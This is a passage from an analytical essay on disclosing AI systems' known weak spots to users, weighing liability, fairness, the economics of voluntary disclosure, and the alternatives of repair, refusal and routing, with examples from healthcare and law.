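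**The user can act.** A radiologist can read a scan unaided, and the lawyer in Philadelphia can search the court's own records, but her client can do neither. KFF found in March that 58% of people who had used AI for advice on their physical health later followed up with a doctor. But among people who had used AI for health, 19% gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% (38% of those under 30) had no regular provider or could not get an appointment. Advice to ask a doctor first is of little use to people who turned to the chatbot because they couldn't see one.

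**Telling users about a known weakness takes little work if the result already exists.** Producing a new result can take a lot. The pathologists wanted to know how the AI handled particular kinds of tissue, such as crushed samples, but the team had no labels for these and at first did without them, because getting them would have taken a lot of experts' time. A deployer also has to retest after each update, and every warning takes some of the reader's attention. Patients in *Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* preferred the shortest of several notices, a single sentence stating that the doctor had written the message "with the support of automated tools". Also naming a weak spot would make the notice longer.

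The four premises hold best for a hospital that already has test results and doctors who can work without the tool. They hold less well for patients without a doctor. They hardly hold at all for someone asking who directed an obscure film, because the risk is too small to matter.

Another argument doesn't need the third premise. Some physicians in the prostate cancer study thought that telling patients about AI was part of respecting their autonomy, whether or not the patients could act on the information. In *From resistance to reliance*, 10 of 18 radiologists likewise thought that patients should know about AI and be able to consent to it. Five saw no need for this as long as a radiologist reviewed the results.

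Both groups were talking about disclosing the use of AI, but the second group's argument also bears on disclosing its weak spots. A radiologist's review protects the patient only if the radiologist notices the AI's mistakes, and even very experienced readers often missed them in the mammogram experiment. Anyone who thinks this review makes it unnecessary to tell patients about the AI therefore has a strong reason to tell radiologists where it is likely to fail.

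### Blame, fairness and misuse

A company could publish where its model is likely to fail and then blame anyone harmed by those failures. Mei and colleagues describe something similar with privacy notices. Some people accept the terms because they have no alternative, and others come to believe wrongly that they are in control.

In 2026, a German court refused to let Google shift the blame in this way, Marai and colleagues report. It held the company directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, and rejected the defence that users knew not to trust AI blindly. The court noted that nothing had warned readers that the content was unreliable. Companies might conclude that a more specific warning would have protected Google, as critics of disclosure fear.

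The best reply is to separate the duty to inform from the responsibility for harm. *How to use AI safely for your own healthcare* (Tanatarova, 2026) describes a draft Utah bill that does this. The bill would require healthcare providers to tell patients about certain AI systems, and would also determine whether developers, doctors or healthcare organisations are responsible for the systems' errors. A warning should reduce a company's responsibility only if the user could reasonably have acted on it, so a notice that sends a parent to a closed pharmacy would not reduce the company's responsibility.

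Disclosure can also be unfair to people the model already serves badly. A Zulu speaker who reads that a chatbot is often wrong in Zulu may have no other source of advice. She could switch to English, but if her English is poor, the answers might get worse, as they did for simulated patients in *MedRoundsQA*. The warning would then discourage her from using the chatbot without giving her an alternative.

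Withholding the error rates would not improve the Zulu answers, however. The people who choose the model can do the most with this information. *HealMed* found that models differ greatly in Zulu, so a clinic with their scores could pick a better one. This is a reason to give the error rates to institutions and to give individual speakers a way to reach help in their own language.

Publishing weak spots could also help people who want a system to fail. Mei and colleagues warn that attackers can exploit information about how a system works and that disclosure has to be balanced against security. The danger depends on the weak spot. Learning that a chatbot gets children's doses wrong gives no one power over anyone else, but someone who learns which false claims an insurer's software tends to miss could profit from it. In a case like the insurer's, the developer can tell the institution in confidence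 so that it can add human checks, and keep the details out of public documents.

### Why companies may keep quiet

A company that tests its model on forty topics and lists the six worst could look less reliable than a rival that tested none. Economists have studied this problem for decades. Their simplest theory, which *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) summarises, predicts that nearly all companies will still disclose quality voluntarily if disclosure costs nothing and buyers can verify it.

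Suppose four companies' chatbots get 5%, 15%, 25% and 35% of children's doses wrong. If no company publishes its figure, buyers will assume each chatbot has the average error rate, 20%. The two best companies then gain by publishing. Buyers now assume 30% for the two that are still silent, so the company with 25% publishes as well. That leaves one silent company, and everyone can work out that it is the worst. Economists call this process "unravelling".

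In practice, voluntary disclosure is often incomplete. Erlei and colleagues cite research in which sellers published good news, delayed or buried bad news, and made products harder to compare. For example, makers of healthy foods volunteered nutrition labels, while makers of unhealthy ones often did not. With AI, buyers may never notice that a company has published nothing about doses. The company may not know its own error rate, and companies that know theirs may have used different tests.

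In the experiment with the rash, people preferred an AI trained on data that represented the American population, but they treated an AI trained mostly on data from wealthy white men no differently from one whose training data were unknown. A company with unrepresentative data would therefore have lost nothing by admitting it. Unravelling depends on buyers being suspicious of silence in this way. However, the researchers printed "No information received" in the table people used to compare the AIs, and real products carry no such line. The experiment also always gave people a performance level, so it can't show whether admitting poor performance puts people off more than staying silent about it.

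Erlei and colleagues ran their own experiment on partial disclosure. Participants judged skin images, loan applications and hotel reviews, and for each one they could decide for themselves or hand the decision to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones did much worse. Some participants saw each system's accuracy on a test. But a third of the bad systems also scored well on that test, because their training data were too poor for them to do as well elsewhere. A good score therefore meant less when bad systems were common:

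| Bad systems in the pool | Systems with a good score | Good systems among them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 8 | 7 (88%) |
| 6 of 10 | 6 | 4 (67%) |
| 9 of 10 | 4 | 1 (25%) |

Seeing the scores helped people avoid the bad systems among the ten, enough to offset an increase from three bad systems to six. The scores helped less when nine were bad. Like those scores, a published benchmark average is an imperfect signal.

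Another group saw all the information and could identify the one good system out of ten. They still used it for only about 58% of their decisions, and earned about 20% less than if they had always used it. Erlei and colleagues conclude that short, enforceable disclosure rules may work better than complete reports.

Such rules would need to apply the same tests to every company. Mei and colleagues also think that honest disclosure will depend on strong rules and norms, because companies' interests conflict with those of their users. A common form that required an entry for every topic, even if only "not tested", would stop companies from looking better by measuring less. But companies can also game mandatory rules. Erlei and colleagues note that when American hospitals and doctors had to publish results, some became more selective about which patients they treated. A developer could similarly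 make its model refuse hard questions.

### Repair, refusal and routing

Instead of telling users about a known weakness, a deployer could have the model repaired, make it refuse questions in the weak area, or send those questions to a person or a better tool. The case for this is strong, because none of these measures depends on users noticing a warning, and product liability law already favours removing a danger over warning about it.

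Fixing a model's weaknesses is usually best when it is feasible, and the pathologists' requests for disclosure helped bring about fixes. When the AI stopped improving, Cai and colleagues paid for the detailed labels after all, and used them both to train the model on difficult tissue and to tell pathologists how well it handled that tissue. The pathologists also worried more about tumours the AI missed than about false alarms, which they could check themselves, so the team adjusted the AI to miss fewer tumours.

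But repair takes time, and users need a warning in the meantime. The deployer usually can't retrain a model it bought, and some weaknesses are outside the developer's control too. For example, more training won't help a legal assistant find a ruling that isn't in its database.

Refusal makes sense when a user asks about stopping a medicine. Naheed Ali, a physician quoted by Tanatarova, advises people never to use AI to change or stop a medicine without speaking to a doctor or pharmacist. In October 2026 the family of a woman with epilepsy sued OpenAI, alleging that she died after ChatGPT gave her dangerous advice and she tapered off her medication. Refusal also makes sense when a model is weak at the whole purpose of a product. Tanatarova reports that Northwestern Medicine tested ten apps that check photographs for skin cancer and that none met the benchmarks for identifying worrying spots.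 Such an app should probably not give a verdict.

Whether refusing to answer works better than giving a warning depends on what users do next. Suppose, again with made-up figures, that a chatbot is right on half of the questions in a failure region. Half of its users can ask a pharmacist, who is right 90% of the time. The other half have only their own judgement as an alternative, which is right 40% of the time, so they keep the chatbot's answer if they get one.

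| What the chatbot does | Right answers per 100: can reach a pharmacist | Right answers per 100: cannot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers without a warning | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Adds a warning, and 60% of those who can reach a pharmacist ask one | 74 | 50 | 62 |
| Refuses | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| Connects everyone to a pharmacist | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Refusal does slightly better than the warning on average, but it helps only people who already had access to a pharmacist and leaves the others worse off than if the chatbot had answered. The warning would do better than refusal only if more than 75% of the people who can reach a pharmacist acted on it, which is a lot to expect given how often doctors override drug alerts. Refusal is also harmful when software is bad at recognising the region, because it then blocks good answers to other questions. And some people who get no answer will ask another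 chatbot, which may be worse.

Routing gives the best results in this example and is closest to what the public says it wants. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that 52% of adults were open to AI translating for patients if a human did a final review, while 26% would let it translate on its own. 5% would accept AI deciding insurance claims without human review.

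The main limit on referrals is the number of people available to handle them. If a chatbot gets 30% of children's doses wrong and a pharmacist gets 3% wrong, 100 referrals prevent 27 errors. In a region where the chatbot gets only 8% wrong, the same 100 referrals would prevent five. Pharmacists' time is therefore best spent on small regions with high error rates. Elsewhere, a deployer may only be able to offer a warning.

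Routing to a better model avoids this limit. A clinic could send only its Zulu questions to a model that handles Zulu well, and patients would not have to do anything. But the clinic would need an internet connection, which some clinics that use small offline models lack. It would also have to send patients' details to another company. In KFF's March poll, 77% of adults were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

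A warning is probably the best of these options for the lawyer in Philadelphia. Refusal would deprive her of accurate, useful appellate cases, and a repair would require someone to collect the local rulings first. She can search for the missing ruling herself, and she would know that she needs to if she saw a one-sentence warning above the answer, with a link to the court's records.
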